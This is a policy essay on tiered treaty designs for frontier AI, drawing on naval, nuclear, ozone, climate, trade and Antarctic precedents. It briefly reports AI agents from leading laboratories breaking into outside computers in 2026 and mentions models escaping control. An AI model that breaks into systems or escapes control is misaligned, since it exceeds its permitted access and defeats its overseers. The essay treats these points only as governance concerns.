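By 1934 a different Japanese government wanted the ratio abolished. It gave notice on 29 December, and its ambassador, Saito, explained that it wanted a new and fairer treaty (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). Papers Past's *Full Security* quotes him as offering to scrap half the Japanese navy if all three powers accepted the same maximum. The American secretary of state, Hull, replied that nations should have equal security, which did not require equal armaments (Hull 1934, *Press Release Issued by the Department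 of State, December 29, 1934*).

Singh later used "equal security" to argue for an Indian bomb, so either side can use the phrase. Hull had a reasonable case, because the American and British fleets had several oceans to cover and equal fleets would have made Japan the strongest power in its own waters. But Japan could fairly ask why the countries with the two largest navies should decide how much security it needed.

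The powers did not agree on a replacement, and the treaty ended on schedule. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed.

The expiry clause let Japan leave lawfully but did not get it better terms. The clause was probably not much to blame for what followed. Japan had already seized Manchuria and announced that it was leaving the League of Nations, and such a government might have broken a permanent treaty without two years' warning. The drafters made a worse mistake by letting one party's exit release all the others. They also gave Japan no prospect of a larger share if it stayed.

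### The Iran deal, attacked from the other side

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 set time limits on extra restrictions that applied to a single have-not. Iran accepted stricter limits than the NPT's in return for sanctions relief, and most of them were to end in stages. Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance* lists October 2023 as the end date for UN restrictions on Iran's missiles and October 2025 for the Security Council resolution behind the deal. The limits on enriching uranium were due to phase out by 2030. Monitoring of key sites could last 25 years, and bans on some weapons-related work were permanent (Arms Control Association, 2021).

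The dates in the deal made Iran's special status a long probation, after which Iran would be treated much like any other party without nuclear weapons. President Trump objected to this time limit when he left the deal in May 2018, calling its sunset provisions "totally unacceptable". Illinois Public Media's *Trump* quotes his prediction of a regional arms race: "Everyone would want their weapons ready by the time Iran had theirs." He also complained about inspections and missiles, so the dates may not have been the deciding reason he left.

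Iran then began to ignore the limits, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the Iran Nuclear Deal?*, and nobody found out how the main expiry dates would have worked if the deal had held. The missile restrictions did end in 2023, but Valerie Lincy, who runs an American arms control project, said in The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal* that Iran had long flouted them.

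An expiry date may even have hastened the end of the Iran nuclear deal. The power to bring back UN sanctions was due to expire in October 2025, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The European governments that used it that August had other reasons, above all Iran's stock of enriched uranium, but the deadline gave them an extra reason to act.

Trump's objection to the dates would also apply to AI, because reaching a set date doesn't show that a danger has passed. If frontier models are more dangerous in 2031 than in 2026, a tier that began in 2026 and simply expired in 2031 would free many new developers from its restrictions when the danger was greater than at the start.

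### Five years at the speed of AI

Whether a time limit is short depends on how fast the technology changes. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, was doubling about every four months. METR's longer record, from 2019 to 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months.

| Length of term | Growth in task length, doubling every four months | Growth, doubling every seven months |
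|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 times | about 3 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | about 11 times |
| 5 years | about 33,000 times | about 380 times |

If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will double fifteen times in five years, which multiplies it by 32,768. A system that can do a one-hour task today could then do one that takes a person about sixteen years of full-time work. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the trend must slow at some point, perhaps well before five years are up. At the same rate, AI would in 25 years complete tasks that would take a person longer than the age of the universe.

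Even at the slower rate, a five-year term is a long exclusion, and the excluded states might gain very little when it ends. Suppose a treaty lets Brazil train in 2031 the models it could not train in 2026. By then, anyone might be able to buy much better ones. Brazil would want the right to train models at the 2031 frontier, which is much riskier to promise.

Shorter terms would help, but they have drawbacks. A company can't plan a data centre around a right that might expire in a year, and frequent renewals would take up a lot of diplomats' time, since preparing for the 1995 decision took several long meetings. Two years might be a tolerable compromise.

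### Could the lead become permanent first?

A head start gained under a two-tier regime could last beyond the regime's expiry. Leading laboratories already use their models to help build the next ones, and they can spend their profits on chips. Engineers from barred countries would probably move to where the interesting work is. If AI also brought a decisive military advantage, the countries that held it could ignore the expiry date.

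The main evidence against a permanent lead is how quickly followers have caught up so far. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind, but their developers were free to train. With a doubling every four months, a laboratory that stands still for five years falls fifteen doublings behind, compared with one doubling for a laboratory that stays four months behind. If it then improved twice as fast as the leader, it would need another five years to catch up. If the treaty had allowed publication, it could catch up much sooner by copying published methods or starting from an open model.

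The have-nots' leverage would shrink as the gap grew. In 1995 the nuclear-weapon states needed other governments' support to extend the NPT. In 2031 an AI leader with a very large advantage might need nothing from Kenya, and the vote Kenya had waited five years for would then no longer matter.

A cap on the leaders' training during the term would protect the have-nots better than the expiry date alone, because the gap wouldn't widen and the leaders would still have a reason to bargain at the end. The have-nots should also ask for concessions such as inspection rights at the start of the term, when the leaders most want their signatures.

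### What expires, and who decides

Before the 1995 conference, the South African diplomat Peter Goosen charted five ways to extend the NPT. These options suit an AI treaty equally well. The last row below, a privilege that shrinks, is an addition to his list.

| Design | What happens at the end of a term | Who gains from deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite | The tiers continue | The haves |
| Automatic renewal | The tiers continue unless a majority objects | The haves |
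| Renewal by vote | The tiers end unless a majority approves | The have-nots |
| Conditional renewal | The tiers continue only if the haves have met set conditions | Depends on who judges |
| Single fixed period | The tiers end | The have-nots |
| Shrinking privilege | The gap has already closed | The have-nots |

The last column is right only if the have-nots can accept what replaces the tiers. If all limits lapse, as they would have under the NPT, a have-not that votes against renewal also frees its neighbours from those limits. An AI treaty could instead end only the leaders' exemption, which would put them under the common cap on training. The have-nots could then refuse to renew without making themselves less safe. The leaders might leave the treaty rather than obey the cap, but they would have to break with everyone else to do so.

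Who votes matters as much as the default. A simple majority of all parties would let small states outvote the two leaders, who would probably not sign on those terms. If each leader could block the end of its own exemption, the exemption would never end. A fair division might let a majority of the have-nots decide whether the exemption continues, and require the leaders' agreement as well before anyone raises the common cap.

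Leaders would lobby hard before each vote. Du Preez thinks many governments on Canada's private list would have voted the other way in public, where the rest of the Non-Aligned Movement could see them. A secret ballot would protect a poor country from a leader that threatened to cut off its cloud services, but the poor country's parliament could not check how its government had voted.

Shrinking the leaders' privileges gradually would avoid a sudden change at the end. Suppose the leaders may use 10^26 operations in a training run and everyone else 10^24. If the lower cap rises tenfold each year, the tiers disappear in two years, and the others can see after one year whether the leaders are keeping their word. Japan never had such a prospect under its fixed ratio. However, each step would let more developers do dangerous work. Lowering the leaders' cap towards everyone else's would close the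 gap without that risk, though the leaders would like it much less.

Tying expiry to safety evidence would deal with Trump's objection, because the tiers would last as long as the danger did. But the leading laboratories would produce most of that evidence, and a laboratory that reported its methods were safe would be letting in competitors, so it could repeatedly ask for more time to keep its privilege.

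The treaty could remove that incentive by making the leaders prove their case by the deadline. If they show that developers can control frontier models, there is less reason to keep others out, and if they can't show it, they should stop too. Either result would end a tier based on a list of names. The leaders could still argue that their models are safe only because they have rare expertise and unusually good security. If that is true, the treaty should state the standard and admit any country that meets it.

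## Do treaties with lighter duties for poorer states offer a better model?

Several treaties on trade and the environment give states unequal duties, yet critics seldom call them apartheid. The inequality favours poorer countries, which get more time, money or freedom while rich countries carry the heavier duties. The best of these treaties also move all states towards the same rules. The NPT, by contrast, lets five powerful states keep nuclear weapons and sets no date for them to lose that right.

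Treaties with lighter duties for poorer states usually place the heaviest duties on the states that have done the most to cause the problem. A defender of AI tiers could cite them to show that unequal terms are normal, but they are poor precedents for exempting the leading AI states from limits.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits CFCs and other gases that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country qualified for lighter duties if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled substances per person each year. The average American then used more than a kilogram. A qualifying country could delay its cuts for ten years "to meet its basic domestic needs" and increase its consumption in the meantime, up to 0.3 kilograms per person. The test used trade and production figures,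 so nobody had to judge which countries were trustworthy.

China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, mainly because substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals would cost them more. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Although India was still refusing to sign the NPT, it evidently could accept a treaty with two classes of state when the terms favoured its own class.

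The Multilateral Fund's budgets from 1991 to 2026 total about $6.2 billion by its own figures, though this counts some money twice because unspent funds carry over. The Protocol also makes poorer countries' duties depend on that money. A developing country that cannot comply because help has not arrived may notify the secretariat, and the other parties then suspend the non-compliance procedure at least until their next meeting.

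Lighter duties are still binding. The Protocol restricts trade in the controlled gases with countries outside it, and parties can lose their trading rights too. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) notes that in 2025 the parties suspended North Korea's trade in HCFCs, a later family of ozone-depleting gases, the first penalty of its kind.

All 198 parties to the underlying ozone convention have joined the Protocol. According to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites a 2022 assessment that projected the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Differentiated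 duties don't fully explain this success, because a small number of chemical companies made most of the gases and soon had substitutes to sell. A laboratory that gives up frontier AI has no obvious substitute.

The parties still argue about money. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The treaty's technical panel had estimated that poorer countries needed $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports. Australia and the United States had argued in July that the previous budget far exceeded what those countries needed. The $335 million left over gives their argument some support, though slow projects can also leave money unspent.

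The Protocol is also weak at reclassifying countries as their economies grow. China still has the later deadlines of a developing country. This causes less resentment than it might, because China must stop consuming HCFCs by 2030, except for small amounts for uses such as servicing old equipment, and that is only ten years after developed countries had to reach nearly the same point. For HFCs, which warm the climate but don't harm the ozone layer, developed countries must cut to 15% of their baseline by 2036. Developing countries must cut to either 20% by 2045 or 15% by 2047, depending on their group.

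### From lists of countries to self-set pledges

The UN climate convention of 1992 refers to "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". All states share responsibility for the climate, but rich ones caused most of the early warming and can afford to do more. Negotiators applied this principle by listing the developed countries and the former communist states of Europe in Annex I of the convention. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets only for states on that list.

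No formula linked Kyoto's list of countries with targets to wealth or emissions. Ukraine had a target, while the far richer Qatar and Singapore had none. Nobody could add a country to the list without its consent, and the treaty set no date for the others to take on targets.

Kyoto's exemption for developing countries made US ratification politically impossible. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound the United States without new commitments from developing countries in the same period, and the United States never ratified the protocol. China became the largest emitter about ten years later and still had no target. When Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, it complained that the protocol did not bind the world's two largest emitters. Developing countries could fairly reply that the average Indian emitted less than a tenth as much as the average American.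 But Kyoto's list of countries with targets could not reflect both that gap and China's growth.

The 2015 Paris Agreement lets every country set its own pledge. Developed countries should lead with absolute cuts across their whole economies, while the agreement only encourages the rest to move towards such targets. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), which draws lessons from climate talks for AI, gives much of the credit for this wording to pressure from India and its allies.

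The Paris Agreement brought in nearly every state, although the United States has since left twice. In exchange for this broad membership, the parties let each state decide how much it would do. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) found that most countries submitted their latest pledges late and that the pledges were too weak in total.

The old division also survives in speeches. At the climate talks in Antalya in November 2026, India complained on behalf of a group of developing countries that a text diluted rich countries' historical responsibility. The group includes China and Saudi Arabia, according to Business Standard's *EU, Russia and Arab states derail COP31 talks*. The poorest countries have a stronger complaint, which is about money. Down To Earth's *COP31* puts developing countries' climate adaptation needs at $305 billion a year by 2035,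 and the foreign public money they received for adaptation in 2024 at about $30 billion.

### Developing countries by their own account

The World Trade Organization gives developing members what it calls special and differential treatment. Lenk explains in *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country* that these members get longer to apply new agreements, can make smaller commitments in negotiations, and receive help in building up their administration. WTO agreements don't define a developing country, so members may declare themselves to be one. Only the poorest group, the least developed countries, has an outside test, because the WTO uses a UN list based on income and other measures.

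WTO members decide for themselves whether they count as developing countries, and so qualify for special treatment. This spares the WTO an argument about each new member, but countries have little reason to give up the status as they grow richer. In 2019 the United States proposed to exclude OECD and G20 members, countries the World Bank classed as high-income, and countries with at least 0.5% of world trade in goods from special treatment in future negotiations. China, India and South Africa objected that large gaps in income per person remained. Under American pressure, Brazil and South Korea agreed that year to stop claiming it in new talks.

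China followed on 23 September 2025, when Premier Li Qiang announced that it would seek no new special treatment in current or future negotiations. Kanth (2025), in *Trade*, reports that China kept its developing-country status and the terms on which it had joined the WTO. It therefore gave up no existing benefit. According to Fortune (2025), the decision removed one obstacle to a US-Chinese agreement on WTO reform. But Reuters' *WTO Talks Near Deal on Reform Roadmap Amid US-India E-Commerce Deadlock* (2026) reports that six months later the United States and the EU were still arguing that China had exploited the current rules.

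Ravi (2026), in *India's WTO moment is now*, explains that a formal solution is difficult because a separate class for the roughly 30 large emerging economies could split the Global South and weaken its bargaining power. He would rather each of these economies give up what it comfortably can, starting with India. This would avoid an argument over labels, but a country could decide that it can't comfortably give up anything.

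Poorer WTO members complain that their special treatment is too vague to be much use. In March 2026 ministers adopted a decision to make it more "precise, effective and operational" in the agreements on food safety and product standards. The WTO's *Members consider pragmatic approaches to talks on special and differential treatment* (2026) shows that members were still discussing further proposals in late November, 31 years after the WTO was founded.

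### Why the ozone treaty caused less resentment

| Regime | Who gets lighter duties | Money | Common end point | States that grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Developing countries below 0.3 kg per person | A fund for the extra costs | Zero for most ozone-depleting gases | Keep later deadlines, which still arrive |
| Kyoto Protocol | Every country not on a list | General promises | None | Stay off the list unless they agree to join |
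| Paris Agreement | Each country chooses its own pledge | A collective goal | A shared temperature goal, with no set national limits | May pledge more |
| WTO | Members that call themselves developing | Training and technical help | Differs by agreement | May give up benefits |

The fund seems to have mattered a great deal in the ozone treaty, since China and India joined only after the parties had agreed on it. The numerical test also helped, because a government could check its own position. Montreal had no good way to move a growing country into the heavier class, but its deadlines for poorer states had much the same effect. Kyoto had neither such deadlines nor a way to reclassify poorer states without their consent, so as China grew, the whole arrangement came to seem unfair to the states with targets.

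These are only a few regimes, and some faced much harder problems than others. Replacing the gas in a refrigerator is much easier than replacing coal, so Kyoto might have failed even with better rules for classifying states.

### Why a grace period would not work for frontier AI

*Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) cites the climate principle as a major example of tying duties to what each actor can do. The most direct way to apply it to frontier AI would be to copy the Montreal Protocol by stopping the leaders now and giving everyone else another ten years. But the treaty would then permit new developers even though its purpose is to limit their number.

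Suppose five leaders stop and fifteen newcomers carry on, again with an invented yearly risk of 1% each. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 14% in the first year and 78% over ten years. Newcomers would probably be less dangerous at first, but they would have plenty of time to catch up with leaders who have stopped.

Ozone damage accumulates, so a few more refrigerators in a poor country do only a little more harm, but a single AI system that escaped control could do enormous harm by itself. The Montreal Protocol could also limit the grace period to a country's domestic needs. A data centre in an exempt state can serve customers anywhere, so an American company that had to stop training at home would rent a data centre there.

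Per-person allowances also make little sense for training. A model's danger depends on what it can do, not on how many people live in the country that trained it. If limits on training compute were proportional to population, India's would be about four times that of the United States, and Iceland could hardly train anything. Limits that each state set for itself, as under the Paris Agreement, would fail too, because the most permissive state's limit would determine how dangerous a model anyone could build.

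### What can vary and what cannot

The limit on training has to be the same everywhere and start on the same day. So do the security rules for storing dangerous models, the inspectors' right to enter large data centres, and the ban on helping someone else exceed the limit. If a poor state could opt out of any of these, it would become the obvious place to break the rules.

States can differ in how much they pay, how often they report, and how long they get to pass laws and train officials. They can also regulate models below the ceiling as they choose, since those rules mainly affect their own people. For example, Kenya might allow a medical chatbot that France forbids, or Brazil might make companies pay more when a model gives bad financial advice.

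Having richer states pay more of the costs suits a ban that applies equally to every state much better than a regime that licenses only a few leading states to develop stronger models. If the United States could go on training such models and Kenya could not, their rights would still be unequal even if the United States paid for inspections in Kenya.

### One ceiling, with different bills

Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10^24 operations per training run. In this example, the limit applies to every country from the same date. The other numbers are invented unless they have a source.

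Suppose an H100 chip performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second in training. A site with 1,000 of them would reach the limit in 29 days, and one with 100 would need about nine and a half months. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the larger site continuously but could visit the smaller one every three months. They would use the same schedule in Texas and Kenya but do most of their work in Texas, which has far more large sites. They would also need a register of chip sales, since a company could otherwise split one big run among many small sites.

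Suppose inspection costs $300 million a year, slightly less than the yearly average of the ozone fund's largest budget. Countries with at least 1% of the world's AI computing power pay in proportion to their share, and the rest pay nothing. Epoch AI puts the United States' share at about 75% and China's at about 15%. If the other paying countries together hold 8%, the United States would pay about $230 million, China $46 million, and the others a total of $24 million. At 2025 prices, the American payment would buy about 7,400 H100s, less than a tenth of the number xAI's Colossus opened with.

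Countries below 1% get three years to pass laws and set up an office. Until then, international staff inspect their sites, and the ceiling applies in full. A Kenyan university that wants to use 10^23 operations for a model of disease goes through the same safety review as a Californian company, but the fund pays for the university's review. Neither can get approval for 10^25 operations.

The treaty body recalculates the shares every two years, so a growing country starts paying when it reaches 1%. The threshold decides only who pays, so crossing it does not change a country's right to train or require the country to earn anything by good conduct. A government just below the threshold might want to hide chips to avoid paying, but inspectors would be counting them anyway.

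This arrangement would still leave the leaders with the stronger models they had already trained, and a ceiling would preserve that advantage by stopping anyone from catching up. Developing countries make a similar complaint about climate change, that rich countries used up the carbon budget before the limits arrived. The comparison is imperfect, since training a model in 2026 does not use up a shared allowance. Poorer states could reasonably ask for copies of the older models that are safe to share, to run on their own machines where no foreign company could switch them off.

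Poorer states would also have less leverage than under the ozone treaty, which lets a developing country plead that it missed a target because the promised money never came. An AI treaty could accept that excuse for a late report, but not for a training run above the ceiling. The penalty for non-payment would therefore have to fall on the states that owe the money. Inspectors could stop approving new training runs in any country that was behind on its payments, which would give American and Chinese companies a reason to press their own governments to pay.

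## Would tiers that a state can qualify to leave answer it?

Treaties that give some states lighter duties mostly classify states by wealth, but a frontier AI treaty could classify them by conduct. Its graduation clause would let any state train the most capable models once it met listed conditions, such as protecting models from theft, testing them thoroughly and admitting foreign inspectors. A government could then move to the upper tier by its own efforts, and it would not have to be an American ally. The NPT has never allowed such a move, because it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

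States would still have unequal rights at any given time, but they would all acquire those rights under the same rule. Driving licences work this way, and few people call them unjust. But licensed drivers don't write and mark the driving test or profit when other people fail it, as states in the upper tier could.

### Earning a vote in Antarctica

Twelve states negotiated the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. Any UN member can join it, but only the "consultative parties" make decisions. According to *Acquisition of consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty* (2009), the original twelve have a permanent right to attend the meetings, while later members keep that right only as long as they carry out substantial research in Antarctica, which can include setting up a station or sending an expedition. Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, counts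 58 parties. Of these, 29 can vote, including the original twelve and 17 that qualified later.

India was a critic before it became a voting member of the Antarctic Treaty. A speaker in a 1983 United Nations debate recalled that India had asked the General Assembly in 1956 and 1958 to discuss Antarctica, without success. India sent an expedition there in the southern summer of 1981–82 and joined the treaty in August 1983. The next month, India and Brazil both gained a vote. The Christian Science Monitor's *United Nations turns the heat on Antarctica's 16-nation 'club'* reported that October that the treaty's members opposed UN interference, and that a US diplomat thought admitting Mexico, China and Nigeria might co-opt opposition in the developing world. China gained a vote in 1985, but Mexico and Nigeria have never had one.

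Malaysia attacked the system from outside. Its prime minister, Mahathir bin Mohamed, called at the UN in 1982 for a new agreement on Antarctica, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Antarctica Should Remain Off Limits to United Nations Meddling*. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the Fiftieth Meeting* (1984) contains the fullest statement of Malaysia's case. Malaysia's delegate, Zain, accepted that the treaty had kept the peace and promoted science. But the consultative parties were now writing rules for mining and claimed to act as trustees for mankind. Zain answered that "trustees cannot be self-appointed" and should have no material interest in the property. He added that knowing how to do research in Antarctica does not make a government an expert on sharing out the continent's minerals fairly.

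The General Assembly agreed with much of this. In December 1988 it voted 100 to 0, with 6 abstentions, that all states should help negotiate any rules on mining (United Nations, 1988). On the same day it voted 111 to 0, with 10 abstentions, to appeal to the consultative parties to exclude South Africa's apartheid government from their meetings (United Nations, *Question of Antarctica*, 1988). South Africa, one of the original twelve parties, kept its seat.

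The self-appointed trustees did eventually protect the continent. Their mining agreement never took effect, and in 1991 they agreed to ban mining instead. Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011 and still has no vote.

Qualifying has recently become harder, because every existing voter has to agree. In May 2026 Belarus, Canada and Türkiye all applied and failed. Ferrada explains that Belarus first applied in 2019, but its admission became politically difficult because it supported Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Ukraine has a vote. Canada's 2021 application then became tied to Belarus's. Russia objected that Canada had no dedicated Antarctic infrastructure and no fully developed national programme. The treaty doesn't strictly require either, though Russia may be right that Canada's research falls short. Nobody outside the group of voters can settle the question, and Canada can only ask the same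 governments again in 2027.

### India's exemption from the nuclear trade rules

India had a similar experience with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. They formed the group after India's explosion of 1974. From 1992 they refused most nuclear trade with any state that kept some of its nuclear sites closed to inspectors, apart from the five recognised nuclear powers. On 6 September 2008 the 45 members exempted India from that rule. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists what India had done or promised:

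- separate its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones, and let the IAEA inspect the civilian sites;
- accept the wider inspections of an Additional Protocol at those sites;
- refuse to pass enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lack it, and help to limit its spread;
- run effective export controls and follow the group's guidelines;
- continue its pause in nuclear testing, and work towards a treaty to end production of fissile material.

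Nominally, India had earned its exemption by good conduct. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh called the decision a recognition of India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials" (*Statement by the Prime Minister on the final outcome of the meeting*, Outlook India).

But the exemption applied to India by name, so another state could make the same promises and get nothing. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* reports that six governments led calls for trade to stop automatically if India tested another weapon. After three days of American pressure, they settled for consultations, in which any one member can block a cutoff. A diplomat said the decision was met with "complete silence". WILPF, a women's peace organisation, condemned the pressure and said the exemption violated the NPT.

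India also gave up little, since it could keep making material for bombs at its military sites. Imported fuel for its power stations left more of its own uranium free for weapons, and Pakistan responded by making more fissile material, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation*.

There is a good case for the principle behind the exemption. Krepon (2016) argues in *Club Membership* that actions and criteria that support the NPT's aims matter more than membership of the treaty. Parekh (2026) notes in *India’s Quest for Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)* that France belonged to the suppliers' group long before it joined the NPT in 1992. Parekh also contrasts India's record with that of Pakistan, where A. Q. Khan's network sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The contrast is real, but India broke its promises to Canada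 and the United States to use their exports peacefully when it exploded a nuclear device in 1974. A fair test would have to specify how many years of conduct count.

India applied for full membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, which would give it a say in the rules, but its bid is still blocked. Pakistan also applied. That December Rafael Grossi, a former chair of the group, circulated nine draft commitments for applicants outside the NPT. The Arms Control Association found that they required nothing of India beyond what it had promised in 2008. Pakistan would have had to meet the same commitments and then win its own exemption before it could trade. An opinion piece in The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, accused Grossi and his successor of consulting selected governments in secret, mainly in India's favour. One useful idea in the draft was that a newly admitted state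 should promise not to block the next applicant.

China wants criteria that would also cover its ally Pakistan, and South Asian Voices reported that at least twelve members were believed to support a criteria-based test. Some of India's old opponents have softened. New Zealand resisted the 2008 exemption until nearly the end, but Asianet Newsable's *Modi, Luxon call for lasting peace in Ukraine via dialogue, diplomacy* reports that the country now welcomes India's possible entry. A firm objection from one member is still enough to keep India out.

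### The "standard of civilisation"

In the nineteenth century European powers treated each other as full members of the legal order, and gave other states a lesser status until those states showed by their conduct that they were "civilised". In 1883 the Scottish jurist James Lorimer divided humanity into civilised, barbarous and savage peoples. No treaty defined "civilised", but diplomats generally looked for courts that protected foreigners and their property, a government able to keep its promises, and permanent embassies. States that fell short often had to accept Western consular courts.

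Japan spent four decades qualifying to be free of foreign consular courts. It hired European legal advisers and rewrote its criminal, civil and commercial codes, and in 1894 Britain agreed to give up its courts there from 1899. Japan's military victories seem to have impressed Europeans at least as much as its legal reforms. The writer Okakura Kakuzō remarked in 1906 that Westerners had thought Japan barbarous while it practised the arts of peace, and called it civilised once it began killing on the battlefields of Manchuria.

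Qualifying did not make Japan an equal. At the Paris peace conference of 1919, Japan proposed a clause on racial equality for the League of Nations. Eleven of the seventeen votes were in favour, but President Wilson, in the chair, ruled that the clause needed unanimity. By then Japan had obtained its own consular courts in Korea and China, like those Western powers had once held in Japan.

The nineteenth-century standard of civilisation measured how closely a society resembled the states judging it, and those states gained trade and legal privileges whenever a society failed. A test of AI security need not work like that, because stolen model weights are dangerous whichever state loses them. But a treaty that reserved frontier training for "responsible" states or those with shared values, without defining either term, would again leave the judging states free to fail others for being unlike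 them.

### Verified companies in unverified countries

The Diffusion Rule's verified-user status came closest to a qualifying test for AI, because companies earned it partly by their conduct. But the "universal" version was reserved for the top tier, so a company in São Paulo could not get it even if its security was better than that of any company in Texas. The company also could not improve Brazil's rank.

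Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would let a country move up by making an "attractive offer", which might include security reforms but could also include lower tariffs or less trade with China. A country could then move up without becoming any safer, while a poor country with excellent inspectors but nothing to trade would stay in its tier.

### Conditions for a fair test

Each of these precedents went wrong in ways that a treaty on frontier AI could avoid.

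The criteria would have to be public, specific and relevant to the danger. "Substantial" research is vague enough for Russia and Canada to disagree about it for years. A criterion such as "inspectors can enter any large data centre within 48 hours" leaves much less room for dispute. The test must also match the right it confers. Zain's point about minerals applies here, since a company's skill at training models is no evidence that its government can contain an accident. The treaty should fix the criteria for several years at a time, so that a government that spends two years preparing is judged by the criteria it prepared for.

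Someone other than the current members should judge whether a state qualifies, because members lose exclusivity with each admission and have their own quarrels and allies. A panel of specialists from both tiers could decide by a two-thirds vote, excluding anyone from the applicant, its close allies or its main rivals. Under that rule, a single government could not have held up Canada or India.

Incumbents should take the same test at regular intervals and lose their status if they fail. The Antarctic Treaty's twelve original parties never have to requalify, and neither do the NPT's five nuclear powers. Retesting would also give incumbents a reason to keep the criteria reasonable, because they could no longer make the test harder without risking their own status.

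Unless applicants get help, whether they qualify will depend on their wealth. Protecting a data centre from another government's hackers is expensive, and few poor countries have people who can do it. A fund like the one under the ozone treaty could pay for training, inspectors and legal drafting.

Finally, a rejected state needs written reasons and an appeal to different people, who must answer by a deadline and can order its admission.

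The right to train would also be of little use without suppliers. Parekh notes that Namibia agreed in 2009 to sell uranium to India but has not done so, because an African treaty restricts the trade. A state that passed an AI test could similarly find that no one would sell it chips, so the members would have to promise to supply every qualifying state on equal terms.

### Two applicants, one test

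Suppose the United States and Brazil apply together under four invented criteria. The assessments use what is known about each country in 2026, but they are guesses about how a panel would rule.

| Criterion | United States | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Hired attackers try for 60 days to steal a model's weights, and fail | Uncertain; strong security teams, but also the most determined thieves | Probably fails at first, for lack of specialists |
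| No AI agent has broken into outside computers in the past two years | Fails | Passes, but has no frontier model to contain |
| A regulator can halt a training run within a day, under a public procedure | Has the power, but lacks the procedure | Could pass a law, but has never used one |
| Inspectors from both tiers can enter every large data centre | Fails if it exempts military sites | Might refuse, to protect trade secrets |

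The United States fails on containment because its leading laboratories disclosed such break-ins in 2026. Its government could fairly object that the criterion punishes honesty, since a company that hid an incident would pass. The panel could meet this objection by failing states that conceal incidents and giving those that report them a set time to fix the cause. On the third criterion, Washington's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed that the government can act quickly, but the order followed no published procedure.

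Brazil's clean record on containment is almost no evidence that it can handle frontier models safely, because it has never handled any and the treaty forbids it to train them. The Antarctic Treaty avoids this problem because a state can do research there before it has a vote. An AI treaty could offer supervised practice. For example, Brazilian engineers could run one of the strongest existing models in an inspected data centre for a year, while outside testers tried to steal it or get it to escape. Brazil might choose not to meet the inspection requirement, given that it has refused the Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections.

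If the United States and Brazil both failed, both would have to wait, but the United States would lose much more because its companies would have to stop training stronger models until it passed. If Brazil passed first, it could train models that the United States could not. Washington would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that allowed this. But a leading state that demanded a guaranteed pass would be asking for permanent membership, like that of the Antarctic Treaty's twelve original signatories.

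### What if everyone qualifies?

Under the Antarctic Treaty, a state that qualifies gets a vote. Adding a voter may prolong debate, but it doesn't make the continent more dangerous. An AI treaty of this kind would give a qualifying state the right to build advanced AI. The main safety argument for tiers was that they would keep the number of developers small, and that argument would no longer hold if many states passed a fair test.

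A perfect test would remove this conflict, because it would admit only developers who could not cause a catastrophe. A realistic test would only lower the risk from each developer. Suppose the world will tolerate a 2% chance of catastrophe a year, and two developers each pose a 1% risk. If twenty qualify, each must reduce its risk to about 0.1% to stay within that limit. The treaty would have to become ten times stricter as states joined, for existing developers as well as new ones. No examiner could tell whether they had met that standard, because a developer with a 0.1% annual risk would be expected to have only one accident in a thousand years.

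The treaty could instead limit the number of places in the upper tier. But if there are five places and six states qualify, the last to apply is excluded, which brings back the NPT's cutoff date in a milder form. States could take turns or draw lots, but taking turns is hard to enforce because a state whose turn has ended still has its engineers, its chips and what it has learned.

A graduation clause may also encourage states to start building powerful models. Critics of the Antarctic system have complained that some governments set up research stations mainly to earn a vote. A surplus research station does little harm, but if AI criteria rewarded experience with powerful models, a state that had been content to use models built elsewhere might start a frontier programme to avoid staying in the lower tier.

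States that qualify could share one laboratory rather than each building their own, so the number of owners could grow without adding developers. Each new member would send engineers and safety staff and vote on what the laboratory trained. A shared laboratory suits open entry better than separate national programmes do, but more insiders could steal a model, and the host country could seize the building. The United States and China would also have to close their own frontier programmes or merge them into the shared one, which neither has offered to do.

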